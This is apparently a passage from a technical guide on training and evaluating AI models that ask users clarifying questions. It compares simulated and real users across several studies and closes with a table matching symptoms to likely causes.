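Training can also change habits that the reward doesn't cover. The model in *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) practised making one tool call at a time and waiting for the result. Its accuracy on a multi-turn tool test rose from 34% to 58%, but it almost stopped making several calls at once, even when the task required it. It also scored 10.6 points lower than a sibling model on a software benchmark. A model that has learned to wait for users might similarly become worse at working alone, so the tests should include tasks with no user to ask.

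### Simulated and real users

Simulated users are usually easier to deal with than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The same agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. One reason is that simulators volunteer more information. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

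This matters for clarifying questions because if a simulated user states its budget unprompted, the test can't show whether the model would have asked for it. Other differences between simulated users and people could also distort the tests. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users were more easily satisfied than people.

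Simulators may also make guessing look safer than it is. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Xindi Huang, 2026) examined conversations in which an assistant had challenged something the user said. A GPT-based simulator disputed the challenge 49% of the time when the assistant was wrong and 21% when it was right. Real users who replied disputed it 24% and 19% of the time, respectively. If a simulator corrects mistakes much more reliably than people do, training with it gives a model less incentive to ask before guessing. Three other simulators behaved more like people on a related measure, so developers have to check the one they use.

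Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. The ranking of the models should stay the same. People should also judge the results, since participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had failed to be successful. (Some of that gap may come from known faults in the benchmark.)

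The study by M R and colleagues provides the best evidence that training with simulated users can help real users. Across 456 rounds, 76 participants tried to reproduce photographs by describing them and answering a model's questions. They could stop whenever they liked, up to a limit of 15 questions. With the trained model, they answered 2.81 questions per round, compared with 4.90 with the untrained model, and got images closer to the photographs. The trained model's advantage was clear after three to five answers, but not after zero or one.

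Although the trained model asked fewer questions, people had more to read and write. Its questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers 17 words longer, so the average conversation grew from 195 words to 267. Rounds still took less time, 440 seconds instead of 534. The study doesn't test whether the model asks questions at the right time, because both models had to keep asking until the participant stopped them. The participants also had a photograph to look at, while real users often don't know exactly what they want.

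Training a model to account for users' limited patience is hard. M R and colleagues also trained a version with simulated users who could stop answering at any point. In tests with similarly impatient simulated users, this version recovered 65.9% of the missing details, while the version trained with patient users recovered 69.1%. They suggest that real people stop answering once they feel they have explained enough, which their simulator did not imitate.

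People seem to tolerate a few relevant questions well. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people help with everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. Half first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences. Only 17% of this group agreed that answering took extra effort, and the group was more satisfied with the assistant than those who got no questions.

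However, people who had answered questions spent less time checking the result, 55 seconds compared with 81 for the others. They accepted more of the correct recommendations unchanged, 76% compared with 61%, but also more of those with a planted mistake, 52% compared with 39%. They were especially likely to miss mistakes in the parts they had discussed. For example, an assistant might ask whether someone wants to install a smart lock themselves and respect their choice, but recommend a lock that arrives after their deadline.

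The recommendations also depended on people's answers, so the study can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of a more personal result. Either way, a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that the answer is right. A developer should check final answers against everything the user asked for, including requirements the model didn't ask about.

Once a model is in use, its logs can show whether it asks more when more is at stake. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. That is encouraging, but a log of questions doesn't include the ones the model should have asked, so someone has to look for those by reading conversations in which it asked nothing.

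### From symptom to cause

The same low score can have several causes, so it helps to run a second check before changing the training.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no questions on ambiguous requests | Low starting rate, or a reward that gives questions no credit | Count questions in the training rollouts |
| Many questions on clear requests | A bonus that is too large, too few clear requests in training, or a faulty count | Read the questions, then test without the bonus |
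| Questions that bring little new information | Vague or repeated questions, or a simulator that misunderstands them | Read the simulator's replies |
| Good questions but no better answers | The model ignores the replies | Swap replies between users |
| Steady asking rate, but worse results when several facts are missing | Loss of second and third questions | Split the results by number of questions needed |
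| Large differences between runs | Unstable training | Compare asking rates at each checkpoint |
| Good results with simulated users but not with people | A simulator that volunteers facts or corrects every mistake | Repeat a small set of tasks with people |
| Satisfied users but wrong answers | People check less after answering questions | Compare the answers with the full list of requirements |
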